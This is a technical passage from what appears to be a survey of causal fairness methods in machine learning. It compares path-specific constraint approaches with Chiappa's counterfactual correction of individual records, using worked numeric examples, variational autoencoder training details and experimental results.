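Here f is the prediction minus what it would be if M and C were both zero. The term f̄(A) is the average of f over the population when the mediators have their baseline distribution. If we average the equation in the same way, the two f terms cancel and leave w₀ + w_A A. So w_A is the direct effect, however complicated f is, and designers can remove the effect by fixing w_A at zero. The same approach works for any identifiable set of unfair routes that includes the direct one.

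To avoid the averaging, they train on past and new applicants together and treat the new applicants' outcomes as missing data. They also let the weight of each record vary, which gives the model another way to satisfy the constraint. The predictions can then use each new applicant's full record, although someone has to retrain the model whenever more applicants arrive. They compared the methods on simulated data:

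| Method | Direct effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| Original method | 0.05 | 3.50 |
| Rewritten model | 0.00 | 3.38 |
| Reweighted records | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Both changes | 0.00 | 1.57 |

Rewriting the model made the constraint easier to impose but barely improved the predictions. Nearly all the improvement came from using the full records. But reweighting makes the effect close to zero in the reweighted population, which may differ from the actual one.

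A simpler approach is to add a penalty to the error the program already minimises. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects through Regularization*, penalise the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing A while the other variables stay fixed. Their method works with any model that learns by following the gradient of its error, and the program needs A only during training. The penalty discourages the effect but sets no limit on it, so how much of the effect remains depends on how heavily the designers weight the penalty.

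Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, found a formula for the best constrained predictor. Let Z be a person's full record, including A, and ψ(Z) the prediction. The problem is to

minimise E[(Y − ψ(Z))²] subject to Θ(ψ) = 0,

where Θ(ψ) is the unfair effect of A on the predictions. The solution is

ψ*(z) = ψ₀(z) − Θ(ψ₀) D(z) / E[D(Z)²].

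Here ψ₀ is the best predictor without the constraint, and D(z) measures how much the unfair effect changes when the prediction for record z changes. Θ(ψ) equals E[D(Z)ψ(Z)], so subtracting the formula's multiple of D from ψ₀ reduces the effect to exactly zero. The corrections average zero over the population, and the constraint raises the mean squared error by Θ(ψ₀)²/E[D(Z)²]. The constraint changes the predictor but not the distribution of the mediators, so predictions for a new person don't require averaging over that person's mediators.

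This shift of focus to the predictor also changes which estimators are suitable. Nabi and Benkeser ran simulations with a wrong model for Y. When they estimated Θ from the model's own predictions, the correction still brought the model's unfair effect to about zero in large samples. An estimate that weighted the actual outcomes failed to do this because it measured the unfairness in those outcomes, and the correction has to match the unfairness in the model's predictions.

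### The graph and the effect must be known

All of these methods need someone to supply the causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that one cannot in general tell whether a predictor discriminates in the sceptic's sense from the joint distribution of the attribute A, the features, the outcome and the prediction. They constructed two causal models that produce identical data. The best predictor is acceptable in one, because all of A's influence passes through a resolving variable, but unacceptable in the other.

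Software can suggest a graph from statistical dependences in the data, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. But they had to specify which variables came earlier in time and reduce each variable in the Adult data to two values to make the computation feasible. If the graph is wrong, training may set the wrong quantity to zero.

The unfair effect must also be identifiable, since the constraint limits a number calculated from the data. If two mediators share a hidden confounder and form a recanting district, the usual formula produces a number other than the unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser suggest three alternatives: measuring the confounder or a reliable substitute, using bounds, or constraining a larger, identifiable set of routes that includes the unfair ones. This last option works only if the effects along all the routes have the same sign. Otherwise an advantage along a fair route could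 cancel a disadvantage along an unfair one, making the total look harmless. If none of these is possible, they would rather leave the problem unsolved for now than apply a correction that preserves the discrimination.

### Zero on average

Even with the right graph and an identifiable effect, most of these constraints apply to an average, so they can guarantee little. In the Berkeley data, with women as the baseline, advantages in some departments already cancel disadvantages in others, so a constraint on the average would leave both almost unchanged.

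With men as the baseline, the direct effect was +7 points in favour of women, and a constraint would require a correction. Suppose the college trains a program to predict the 1973 decisions and applies Nabi and Benkeser's formula, assuming no hidden confounders. For every man, D is −1/P(man). For a woman who applies to department m, it is

D = P(m | man) / [P(woman) P(m | woman)].

This is largest in department B, which attracted 560 men but only 25 women. The corrected predictions for the two departments that admitted most of their applicants are:

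| Department | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 76% | 62% | 63% |
| B | 68% | 49% | 63% | 64% |

In the other four departments, the predictions move by less than one point. The average direct effect is now zero, but women keep a large advantage in department A, and in department B a 5-point advantage has become a 15-point disadvantage. The formula concentrates the correction on the women in department B because there are few of them. With men as the baseline, the constraint weights each department by the number of men who applied, so the predictions for these women strongly affect the unfair effect, while errors in them add little to the total error.

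Nabi and Benkeser themselves point out this tendency, and advise checking which groups the correction affects and considering separate constraints for people with different characteristics. At Berkeley, one could require the direct effect to be zero within each department. This would make the direct effect zero for every applicant if the program bases its predictions only on sex and department.

Doing the same would be harder for an unfair route through a mediator, because sex may have influenced the department choices of otherwise similar people in opposite directions. Kusner and colleagues warned that an average would hide this. An average constraint protects each individual only if the effect is the same for everyone, as in a linear model without interactions. Later researchers have also constrained the unfairness to individuals, using bounds where the data don't determine it.

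Two papers from 2026 impose stricter conditions. One of them, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, requires *counterfactual fairness*, which counts every causal path, and derives a formula for the most accurate predictor that satisfies it. In its example, two students with the same "intrinsic value" who are equally strong relative to their own groups receive the same prediction.

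Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, consider attributes such as age, for which comparing every pair of values would be impractical. Instead of comparing two values, they measure how sensitive each variable on a path is to the one before it. For the path A → M → Ŷ, the condition is

(∂M/∂A) × (∂Ŷ/∂M) = 0

for every value of A and of the unobserved terms, and so for every individual.

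They also want the fair routes to keep their strength in the data. Leaving out A may not achieve this. If age influences reoffending both directly and through prior offences, a model without age will attribute some of age's direct influence to prior offences. Sometimes no predictor can meet both requirements, in which case their algorithm lets the designers trade one off against the other.

One way to satisfy the condition on an unfair path is to make the prediction insensitive to M. This removes the path's effect for every individual, but it also discards the information in M that does not depend on A, such as experience an applicant would have gained regardless of sex. The alternative is to replace M with a version that A does not influence.

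## Correcting the individual's data: Chiappa's latent inference-projection

In February 2018, Chiappa and Gillam proposed latent inference-projection, a method that replaces M, for each person, with a version that A has not unfairly influenced. They train a model on the uncorrected data. When someone applies, the model estimates what their record would have been with A at its baseline along the unfair routes, and predicts from that corrected record. In the 2019 paper, Chiappa revised the method and called it PSCF-VAE, after path-specific counterfactual fairness and the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks described below.

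Chiappa and Gillam avoided constraints for two reasons. First, outside small or linear models, calculating the unfair effect can involve integrals that nobody can solve exactly, whereas a correction removes the effect without calculating it. Second, a constraint changes the model's parameters, so the model no longer describes how the data arose.

### One applicant, corrected

The linear case shows what the correction does. Suppose a company predicts the rating (Y) that a manager would give an applicant, using the applicant's years of experience (M) and score on a skills test (L). A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the baseline is 0. The equations (again invented) are

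M = 5 − 2A + U_M

L = 1 + A + 0.5M + U_L

Y = −A + M + 2L + U_Y

where the unobserved terms are independent and average zero. Managers mark women down by one point, and earlier employers' reluctance to hire women has cost them two years of experience. Suppose we judge both of these influences unfair. Women also score one point higher on the test than men with the same experience, which we accept as fair.

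A woman with four years of experience scored 4 on the test. The ordinary prediction of her rating is −1 + 4 + 8 = 11.

Three unfair routes lead to Y: the direct one, the one through experience, and the one through experience and then the test. Write w_AM for the coefficient of A in the equation for M, and name the other coefficients in the same way. The path-specific effect is

(w_AY + w_AM w_MY + w_AM w_ML w_LY)(a − a'),

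which here is −1 + (−2)(1) + (−2)(0.5)(2) = −5.

To correct her prediction, we first infer her unobserved terms. Women average three years of experience and she has four, so U_M = 1. Women with four years of experience average 4 on the test, so U_L = 0. We then run the equations again without the two unfair terms:

M = 5 + 1 = 6

L = 1 + 1 + 0.5 × 6 + 0 = 5

Y = 6 + 2 × 5 = 16

The equation for L keeps its extra point for women, because that influence is fair, but it uses the corrected value of M. Her test score rises only because she would have had more experience. (In both versions of the paper, the text lists the coefficient of A in the equation for L among the terms to remove. The equations themselves keep it and remove the coefficient of A in the equation for Y.)

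The corrected prediction equals the ordinary prediction minus the unfair effect, or 11 − (−5) = 16. This always holds in a linear model, and every woman gains the same five points. Men's predictions don't change. After the correction, women still average more than men, 14 against 12, because their better test scores still count.

One can also correct a past decision. If a manager had rated this woman 12, one point above the prediction, then U_Y would be 1 and her corrected rating would be 17. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, distinguish judging whether a past decision was unfair to a person from making a new prediction. The first conditions on the decision as well as the rest of the person's record, but when making a new prediction there is no decision to condition on. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) extends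 such counterfactuals to treatment decisions and their downstream effects.

### The same applicant under two constraints

Chiappa uses the linear model to compare the correction with the constraint methods. Suppose Nabi and Shpitser's training sets the two unfair coefficients to zero and leaves the others at their true values. Their method then averages over the mediators. In the fair world, women average M = 5 and L = 1 + 1 + 2.5 = 4.5, so the prediction is 5 + 9 = 14.

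The two missing points come from U_M. She has one more year of experience than the average woman, which is worth one point directly and another through the test. This model predicts 14 for every woman. Training could also satisfy the constraint in other ways, such as by changing the weight on experience, which might change the prediction.

Putting her recorded values into the constrained equation would give 4 + 8 = 12, which removes the managers' bias but not the effect of the two lost years. Chiappa points out that the test score is a problem even though the constraint doesn't change its equation. Her score of 4 is one point lower than it would have been with those two years, which lowers her rating by two points. A fair prediction therefore has to average over L or correct it.

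Kilbertus and colleagues' approach is to constrain only the equation that makes the prediction. The direct coefficient becomes zero, and the weight on M becomes −w_LY w_ML, which is −1 if the weight on L stays at 2. The prediction is then k + 2L − M, where k is a constant. Substituting the equation for L gives

k + 2 + 2A + 2U_L.

M has cancelled out, along with everything the company could have learned about her from experience. If we choose k = 10, so that men's predictions have the right average, she receives 10 + 8 − 4 = 14.

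This is the same number as before, but only because her test score is exactly what one would expect from her experience. The table shows how each prediction would change if she had one more year of experience, or one more point on the test, for reasons unrelated to her sex:

| Method | Prediction | If U_M were 1 higher | If U_L were 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 11 | +2 | +2 |
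| Correction | 16 | +2 | +2 |
| Zeroed coefficients, averaging over M and L | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint that cancels M | 14 | 0 | +2 |

Under the constraint that cancels M, experience counts against an applicant. Of two women with the same test score, the one with less experience gets the higher prediction, because she did better than expected given her experience. Chiappa also considers it unclear how to find such constraints for complex non-linear models.

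### When a record leaves the unobserved terms uncertain

The correction was easy to calculate because only one value of each unobserved term fitted the woman's record. But many variables, such as marital status or choice of department, are categorical, and many values of an unobserved term can lead to the same category.

In this case, Oneto and Chiappa draw many values of these terms from their distribution given the record, run the equations again with each, and average the results. In their example, a college considers applicants' qualifications (Q) and choice of department (D). Unlike Chiappa's earlier paper, the example supposes that women avoid certain departments because of cultural pressure, which makes the route through department unfair. The corrected chance of admission is

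(1/I) Σ P(Y = 1 | a', q, d_i),

where d_i is the department recalculated with A at its baseline and the i-th of I draws. The qualifications q stay as recorded because any influence of A on them is fair in this example.

If only the direct route is unfair, no recorded value needs correcting. Otherwise, the model must represent the unobserved terms explicitly. Chiappa gives each corrected mediator its own latent variable, which is a variable that the model uses but nobody has recorded. With background variables C, the model is

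M drawn from p(M | A, C, H_M)

L drawn from p(L | A, C, M, H_L)

Y drawn from p(Y | A, C, M, L).

The model assumes that its latent variables, H_M and H_L, are independent of A and of each other. L needs a latent variable because M passes an unfair influence on to it. Neural networks can replace the linear equations. For a category such as marital status, the network gives the probability of each value, and for a quantity such as hours of work, it gives the mean of a normal distribution.

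### Training the model

Correcting a person's data requires the distribution of the latent variables H_M and H_L given that person's record. Calculating it exactly means summing the probability of the record over every possible value of these variables, which is usually impossible with neural networks.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced a solution now called the variational autoencoder, which consists of two models trained together. The decoder describes how latent variables produce a record, as in the equations above. The encoder takes a record and returns an approximate distribution for the latent variables that produced it. In Chiappa's method this is a normal distribution, and a neural network calculates its mean and variance. Earlier variational methods fitted a separate distribution to every record, whereas an encoder uses the same parameters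 for all records and so needs only one pass through the network for each new one (Kingma and Welling, 2019, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*).

Let V be the full record (A, C, M, L, Y), H the two latent variables, θ the decoder's parameters and φ the encoder's. Write q for the encoder's distribution q_φ(H | A, C, M, L). Training maximises

F(θ, φ) = E_q[log p_θ(V, H)] − E_q[log q_φ(H | A, C, M, L)],

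averaged over the people in the data. F is never greater than log p_θ(V), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the record. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the encoder's distribution to the exact one. Raising F therefore pushes the model to fit the data and the encoder to become more accurate.

The same quantity can be written as

F(θ, φ) = E_q[log p_θ(V | H)] − KL(q_φ(H | A, C, M, L) ‖ p(H)).

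The first term is high if the decoder can reproduce the record from the latent variables. The second penalizes inferred distributions of the latent variables that differ from p(H), the distribution the model assumes before it has any data about the person. A latent variable that held no information about the record would avoid this penalty, but the decoder would then reproduce the records less well.

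To raise F, training adjusts the parameters in the direction that increases it fastest. This requires knowing how a random draw of H would change if φ changed slightly. The solution is to draw a number E from a standard normal distribution, which doesn't depend on φ, and set

H = μ + σE,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder has calculated. For any given E, one can then work out how H responds to φ.

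The encoder doesn't use Y, since a new applicant has no outcome yet. Leaving Y out loses no information about the latent variables, because they influence Y only through M and L, which the encoder uses. For the same reason, the part of F that concerns Y contains no latent variables. Training fits this part as an ordinary predictor of past decisions from the full record, so the trained model contains any unfairness in those decisions.

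Chiappa suggests that learning the latent variables and the predictor together may be better than Kusner and colleagues' procedure, which infers the latent variables first and then trains a predictor on them. But since F splits into one part for Y and another for the latent variables, learning them together should make little difference. The predictor's inputs matter more, because Kusner and colleagues' predictor removes every effect of A, whereas Chiappa uses the latent variables to rebuild mediators that keep the fair effects.

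### From the record to the latent variables and back

Suppose the woman applies to a company that uses such a model, with record (a, c, m, l). The program makes its prediction as follows:

1. It draws h_M and h_L from the encoder's distribution for her actual record, including her actual sex.
2. It draws a corrected experience M* from p(M | a', c, h_M), with A at its baseline because the arrow from A to M is unfair.
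3. It draws a corrected test score L* from p(L | a, c, M*, h_L). Here A keeps its actual value, because the arrow from A to L is fair.
4. It calculates the expected rating from p(Y | a', c, M*, L*), with A at its baseline again.
5. It repeats these steps and averages the results. Chiappa used 500 repetitions.

The average estimates the mean of Y(a', M(a'), L(a, M(a'))) among people with her record. Oneto and Chiappa mention that one could also save the corrected values as a fair dataset for training other programs, although nobody had tested the method for this.

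The procedure assumes that one group's treatment can serve as the baseline. Chiappa and Gillam also considered a case where it can't. They altered the Berkeley data so that the college both favoured men and discriminated against women. Treating everyone as a man would then have extended the favouritism to women. They therefore drew the value of A used along the unfair arrow at random from A's distribution in the population, and averaged over the draws.

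The method keeps only the information about a person that its latent variables capture, so it can lose some of it. In the linear example, suppose we split U_M into H_M, which the method infers and keeps, and a remainder, which it resamples. If the two parts have equal variance, the best estimate of H_M for a woman with U_M = 1 is 0.5. Her corrected experience then averages 5.5 years and her corrected test score 4.75, so her prediction is 15. This is halfway between the full correction of 16 and the 14 she received when the program averaged over her mediators.

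Some of this loss may be acceptable. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* deliberately redraws such remainders because it treats them as outside disturbances, such as a distracting neighbour who keeps a student from finishing homework. This is reasonable for one evening's homework but harder to accept for years of experience, where the remainder may include effort that the applicant would want the company to count.

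### How a wrong model lets A back in

The correction assumes that the inferred unobserved terms contain nothing that came from A, which may be false if the equations are wrong. Chiappa's example is a linear model of M fitted to data in which M also depends on a non-linear term f(A, C). The model omits this term, so it becomes part of the inferred noise. The method then treats it as a feature of the individual and carries it into the corrected record.

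For a numerical version, suppose half the applicants are women and a quarter of each sex come from a region where employers hardly ever hire women. Women from this region average one year of experience, and everybody else averages five. A linear model allows one effect for sex and one for region, but cannot make the effect of sex depend on the region. The best fit is M = 5.5 − A − 2C, where C is 1 for people from the region:

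| Applicants | True average of M | Linear model | Difference, absorbed into the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women from the region | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Other women | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Men from the region | 5 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Other men | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

The correction adds one year to every woman's experience, although women from the region lost four years and the others lost none.

Neural networks can represent many relationships that a linear model can't, but they may still fit badly. Adding a latent variable isn't enough either. In a simulation, Chiappa and Gillam added a latent variable H_M to the linear model and found that it absorbed the missing term too. H_M was independent of A in the model, but its values inferred from the data were not. They note that Kusner and colleagues also use latent variables without enforcing this independence.

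To check for the problem, one can pool the inferred distributions over all N_a people with A = a:

p̃(H_M | A = a) = (1/N_a) Σ p(H_M | a, c_n, m_n, l_n).

If the model were right, the pooled distributions for women and men would be the same, apart from chance differences. In the regional example, both distributions average zero but have different shapes, so comparing averages would miss the problem. Most women have a small positive value and a few have a large negative one, while most men have a small negative value and a few have a large positive one.

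### The discrepancy penalty

Chiappa's solution is to penalise the difference between the pooled distributions during training, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) had added the same penalty to a variational autoencoder in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, to learn a representation of each person that contained almost no information about A and that any classifier could use to make predictions. They saw that information about A could leak into the latent variables if A was correlated with the outcome, even though their model assumed that the latent variables were independent of A.

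Let h_1, h_2, … be values of H_M drawn from the encoder for people with A = a, and g_1, g_2, … values drawn for people with A = a'. The discrepancy is

D = (1/N_a²) Σ k(h_i, h_j) + (1/N_a'²) Σ k(g_i, g_j) − (2/(N_a N_a')) Σ k(h_i, g_j),

where each sum runs over all pairs and

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

measures how similar two values are. It equals 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The first two terms of D are the average similarity within each group, and the third is twice the average similarity between the groups. With unlimited data, D is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical, so it also detects differences in shape.

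Training then maximises

F(θ, φ) − βD,

with D summed over all the latent variables. The weight β determines how strongly training discourages dependence on A. In 2018, Chiappa and Gillam trained without a penalty at first and then turned it on, for example with β = 0 for 5,000 steps and β = 1,000 afterwards. The 2019 paper instead compares different values of β, from 0 to 10,000.

Comparing every pair of people takes a lot of computation, so Chiappa and Gillam adopted a faster approximation that Louizos and colleagues had used, based on random cosine functions. Chiappa also tried an adversary, a second network that learns to predict A from the latent variables while the encoder learns to prevent this. The adversary gave similar results but was less stable than the discrepancy penalty.

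The penalty makes the contrast with constraint methods less sharp. Chiappa says the method leaves the data-generating process unaltered during training, and it does fit the unfair influences rather than suppress them. But Oneto and Chiappa acknowledge that the method also constrains learning to ensure that the later correction works. A larger β can remove legitimate information from the latent variables along with A's influence, which makes the corrected predictions less accurate.

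A small discrepancy doesn't guarantee that the correction is right for each individual, because the penalty compares women as a whole with men as a whole. Suppose half of the applicants, rather than a quarter, came from the region in the example. The linear model would leave −1 in the noise of women from the region and +1 in the noise of other women, with the signs reversed for men. The noise pooled across regions would have the same distribution for women and men, so D would be zero, but the correction would restore only two of the four years lost by women from the region. Comparing women and men within each region would reveal the problem.

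The later paper *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* also relies on an inferred latent variable, and raises a related concern that bias may persist if this variable remains entangled with A, even when the predictions look the same across groups. Kher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* that existing penalties are only proxies for counterfactual fairness. They use neural networks that follow the causal graph to generate each person's counterfactual record, and a maximum mean discrepancy penalty to enforce the definition directly. They target fairness along every path, so their penalty would need adapting where some of A's influence is acceptable.

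## Correction compared with constraint: accuracy, information and assumptions

Chiappa's main argument for correcting a person's record is that it keeps information that averaging over the mediators discards. The 2018 and 2019 experiments compared the accuracy of corrected and ordinary predictions to measure how much of this information survives.

### Experiments on three datasets

Chiappa and Gillam began with the Berkeley data they had altered to contain sex bias. Only the direct route was unfair, so department needed no correction. They passed it through a latent variable anyway, to see how much information this would lose. They trained the model on 3,500 applicants and tested it on the other 1,026.

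Predictions from department and sex were 71.6% accurate. Without the unfair link, predictions from department alone were 67.9% accurate, which was the method's target. The method reached 67.1%, or about eight fewer applicants predicted correctly. A fair prediction was bound to score below 71.6% here, because accuracy was measured against biased decisions. The test was also easy, because department has only six values.

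The Adult data are harder. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing. Chiappa treated the direct effect of sex as unfair, along with every route that starts with its effect on marital status. The other mediators were education, occupation, type of employer and working hours. The 2019 paper gives these results, to which the last row adds a simple yardstick:

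| Prediction | Accuracy on new records |
|---|---|
| Full record, uncorrected | 82.7% |
| Correction, no discrepancy penalty (β = 0) | 81.2% |
| Correction, β = 5,000 | about 78% |
| Correction, β = 10,000 | 73.4% |
| Nabi and Shpitser's constraint, very loose | 73.8% |
| Nabi and Shpitser's constraint, strict | 73.4% |
| Low income for everyone | about 76% |

Chiappa calls 78% "a fair accuracy" because, with the penalty weight β at 5,000, the inferred latent variables had similar distributions for women and men. As β rose, these distributions lost their separate peaks, which Chiappa interprets as a loss of information. At β = 10,000, the predictions were less accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Even at β = 5,000, they improved on that answer by less than a third as much as predictions from the full record did.

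Some of this loss was avoidable. The program also passed men's records through the latent variables, although men were the baseline and needed no correction. In the 2018 version of the experiment, Chiappa and Gillam compared this with correcting women only. They turned the penalty on after 5,000 training steps:

| Training steps | Uncorrected | Both sexes through the latent variables | Women only |
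|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 80.1% |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% | 76.4% |

After 15,000 steps, nearly half of the lost accuracy came from processing men's records unnecessarily. The last 5,000 steps also seem not to have been worth running. They lowered accuracy by more than four points in either version, while the discrepancy for marital status, which had fallen by a factor of 200, stopped falling. Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether independence from sex requires simpler latent distributions or whether these were a drawback of this particular penalty.

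The third dataset, German Credit, contains 1,000 loan applicants, 300 of whom were in the test set. The unfair routes were the direct one and the one through savings, checking account and housing. Accuracy was 76.0% with or without the correction, at every value of β. The latent variables hardly differed between women and men even without a penalty, so there may have been little to correct. The test set could also have been too small to show a difference of two or three points.

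### How much averaging costs

Nabi and Shpitser had reported 72% accuracy on the Adult data with their constraint and 82% without it. Chiappa's rerun suggests that nearly all of this ten-point drop came from the prediction step, which averages over marital status, education and the work variables instead of using their recorded values. Without a constraint, the unfair effect multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.64. When Chiappa imposed a limit of 3.7, which the model already satisfied, accuracy was only 73.8%. Tightening the limit to 1.05 lowered it by just another 0.4 points.

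Lost information can't fully explain the rerun's low accuracy. A program given only someone's sex, age and nationality can still predict the more common outcome for people like them. If its probabilities are right, it should do at least as well as predicting a low income for everyone, which is right about 76% of the time. The rerun scored lower, so the model's probabilities must also have been wrong. This may be because Nabi and Shpitser's model treats marital status and occupation as continuous quantities with linear relationships.

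A later comparison also points to the prediction step as the source of the lost accuracy. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2020) applied the same kind of limit on the average effect to a neural network. The constrained network was 81.2% accurate on the Adult data, compared with 83.2% for the same network without a constraint. So the rerun is evidence against the 2018 version of the constraint method, but not against constraints in general, because later versions that use each applicant's full record avoid most of the loss.

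### A test with known unfair effects

None of Chiappa's experiments measured whether the corrected decisions were fair. That would require each person's counterfactual record, which real data don't contain. Similar latent distributions for women and men are only indirect evidence that they were.

Chikahara and colleagues generated artificial data from known equations so they could calculate the unfair effect for people with any given record. They compared Nabi and Shpitser's method, Chiappa's method and their own, which limits the probability that a person experiences any unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser's method brought the average effect close to zero but left unfair effects on individuals. Chiappa's method also left effects that varied widely from person to person, although it achieved fairness for individuals on data that suited its assumptions.

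The assumption is that unobserved terms are added to each equation. Suppose that discrimination halves every woman's experience, and that men average six years and women three. A model with additive noise would add three years to every woman's experience, even though a woman with one year has lost only one and a woman with five years has lost five.

Chikahara and colleagues' description fits Chiappa's linear model better than the later neural networks, which can combine sex and a latent variable in other ways. A flexible network could learn that discrimination halves women's experience, but it could also learn many other rules that fit the same data.

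### Equal likelihood, different corrections

In the 2018 preprint, Chiappa and Gillam acknowledge that a hidden confounder of M and Y makes the effect non-identifiable, but suggest that a latent-variable model could still learn the necessary distributions by maximising the likelihood. The corresponding passage in the 2019 paper says only that the effect is non-identifiable.

Wu and colleagues reply that maximum likelihood can't distinguish between causal models that fit the data equally well but imply different effects. Conditioning on one person's record can create this problem even without a hidden confounder.

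The applicant with four years of experience illustrates their point. The equation for experience was M = 5 − 2A + U_M, where A is 1 for women. Suppose U_M has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare two models:

| | Men's experience | Women's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 + U_M | 3 + U_M |
| Model 2 | 5 + U_M | 3 − U_M |

Since U_M is as likely to be positive as negative, both models predict the same distribution of experience for each sex. In model 1, the applicant has U_M = 1 and would have had six years of experience as a man. In model 2, she has U_M = −1 and would have had four. The remaining equations give her a corrected rating of 16 in model 1 and 12 in model 2.

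The discrepancy penalty doesn't help either. U_M is independent of A in both models, and the values inferred from the data have the same distribution for women and men. This independence means that the latent variable doesn't reveal a person's sex, but a given value can still mean something different for a woman than for a man.

Chiappa's experiments used a ten-dimensional latent variable with a normal distribution for each corrected variable. Rotating those ten dimensions for women only, and adjusting the decoder to match, leaves the likelihood and the discrepancy unchanged. There are infinitely many such rotations, and most don't have an obviously absurd interpretation. Model 2 seems far-fetched because whatever brings men more experience brings women less, but even this reversed pattern is plausible for department choice, since some people might choose a competitive department only as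 a man and others only as a woman.

Wu and colleagues are right on the narrow question. Likelihood can select one answer only if the model's form has already excluded the others. In *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, a survey that covers both sides' methods, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) also warn that estimates may stay biased when the data don't identify the latent variables. The correction can still be useful, but its answer depends on assumptions about how the unobserved terms work.

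The dispute has no bearing on new predictions where only the direct route is unfair, since no recorded mediator then needs correcting.

### Assumptions that would make the correction unique

One sufficient set of assumptions for a continuous mediator is that nothing hidden confounds it, and that it always rises with a single unobserved term. The second assumption excludes model 2. A person then keeps their rank when A changes, so that

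F(M(a') | a', c) = F(m | a, c),

where F(m | a, c) is the share of people with A = a and background c whose value of M is at most m. In the example, 84% of women have four years of experience or less. The applicant's corrected experience is therefore the number of years that 84% of men do not exceed, which is six. This calculation needs only the recorded data, and it doesn't require the noise to be additive. If discrimination halved women's experience, it would give back one year to the woman with one and five years to the woman with five.

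*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this idea to outcomes with many dimensions, such as images, where "rank" has no obvious meaning. It gives conditions under which a type of generative model called flow matching learns a unique counterfactual map that preserves rank. The paper builds on a 2023 result about one-to-one mechanisms, in which each value of the unobserved term produces a different outcome. A mechanism that is one-to-one must also have the same direction for women and men, since both models in the table are one-to-one and that is not enough by itself.

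These results don't cover the main correction in the Adult experiment, which is to marital status, because categories such as married, divorced and widowed have no natural order and so no rank to preserve.

Kher and colleagues note that most causal models built from deep generative networks can identify a counterfactual only if the true causal model allows it, which it usually doesn't. They take the more pragmatic approach of adding a "near-world" assumption to training, that the counterfactual record should stay as close as possible to the actual one. In the example, this would favour model 1, where the average squared change in experience between being a woman and being a man is 4, compared with 8 in model 2. The assumption selects an answer, but the data cannot establish that it is correct. If discrimination really did change some people's lives drastically, the assumption would make their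 corrections too small.

### Separating what sex causes from what goes with it

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, object to using a penalty to force latent variables to be independent of A, because it would also remove characteristics that are correlated with sex but not caused by it. They give the example of a woman who went to a women-only school. If she had been a man, her school would have been different but her year of birth would not.

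The DCEVAE model therefore has two latent variables. One explains the features that A influences and must be independent of A. The other explains the rest and may be correlated with A. Using the model requires sorting the features into these two groups, but it doesn't require the complete causal graph.

Kim and colleagues showed the difference on photographs by using several models to add a moustache to pictures of women. Having a moustache is strongly correlated with being a man but doesn't make someone a man. An ordinary conditional autoencoder made the women look like men, while DCEVAE kept them recognisably female.

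The total effect of sex on income in the Adult data was 19.4 percentage points. DCEVAE reproduced it as 18.3 points, and an earlier autoencoder that used a discrepancy penalty like Chiappa's reproduced it as 14.8.

The objection is weaker against Chiappa's model, which keeps age and nationality outside the latent variables and so doesn't remove them. DCEVAE also doesn't settle the dispute with Wu and colleagues. Kim and colleagues prove that one can recover the counterfactual effect from the joint distribution of the latent and observed variables, but the dispute is about whether the data determine that distribution. Their subgroup experiment divided people by race and native country, which sex doesn't influence. Unlike correcting for someone's marital status, estimating the effects within these subgroups doesn't require knowing the same person's mediators under both sexes.

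DCEVAE also handles a different task. It uses a penalty during training to remove the effect of sex along every route, then generates a fair dataset on which designers can train an ordinary classifier. New applicants' records go into that classifier uncorrected.

### What each approach gives up

The methods differ in what they do to the data and in how much the designers have to assume:

| | Nabi and Shpitser's original constraint | Nabi and Benkeser's constrained predictor | Chiappa's correction |
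|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the person | Averages over the mediators | Uses the full record | Keeps what the latent variables capture |
| Model of how the data arose | Changes it to satisfy the constraint | Changes only the predictor | Leaves the unfair effects in, but the penalty alters the latent variables |
| Form of the equations | Flexible in principle, but the effect must be computable | Flexible | Must rule out rival models of the unobserved terms |
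| What the data must identify | An average effect | An average effect | The counterfactual record of each person |
| Who has the guarantee | The population on average | The population on average | Each corrected individual, if the model is right |

The last two rows are connected because a constraint on the average unfair effect guarantees less than a correction for each individual, and so needs weaker assumptions. If the correction's assumptions fail, it may leave an unfair effect even on average.

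The approaches can also disagree about what it means to remove an effect. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate how much accuracy a predictor loses when designers remove the effect along each route. In their linear example,

M = βA + U_M

Y = αA + γM + U_Y,

and the predictor is a weighted sum of A and M. Removing the direct effect means setting the weight on A to zero, at a cost that grows with α². Removing the effect through M as well means setting the weight on M to zero. This adds γ²σ² to the mean squared error, where σ² is the variance of U_M, on top of the cost of losing A's influence through M. The extra term is the price of throwing away information that had nothing to do with A.

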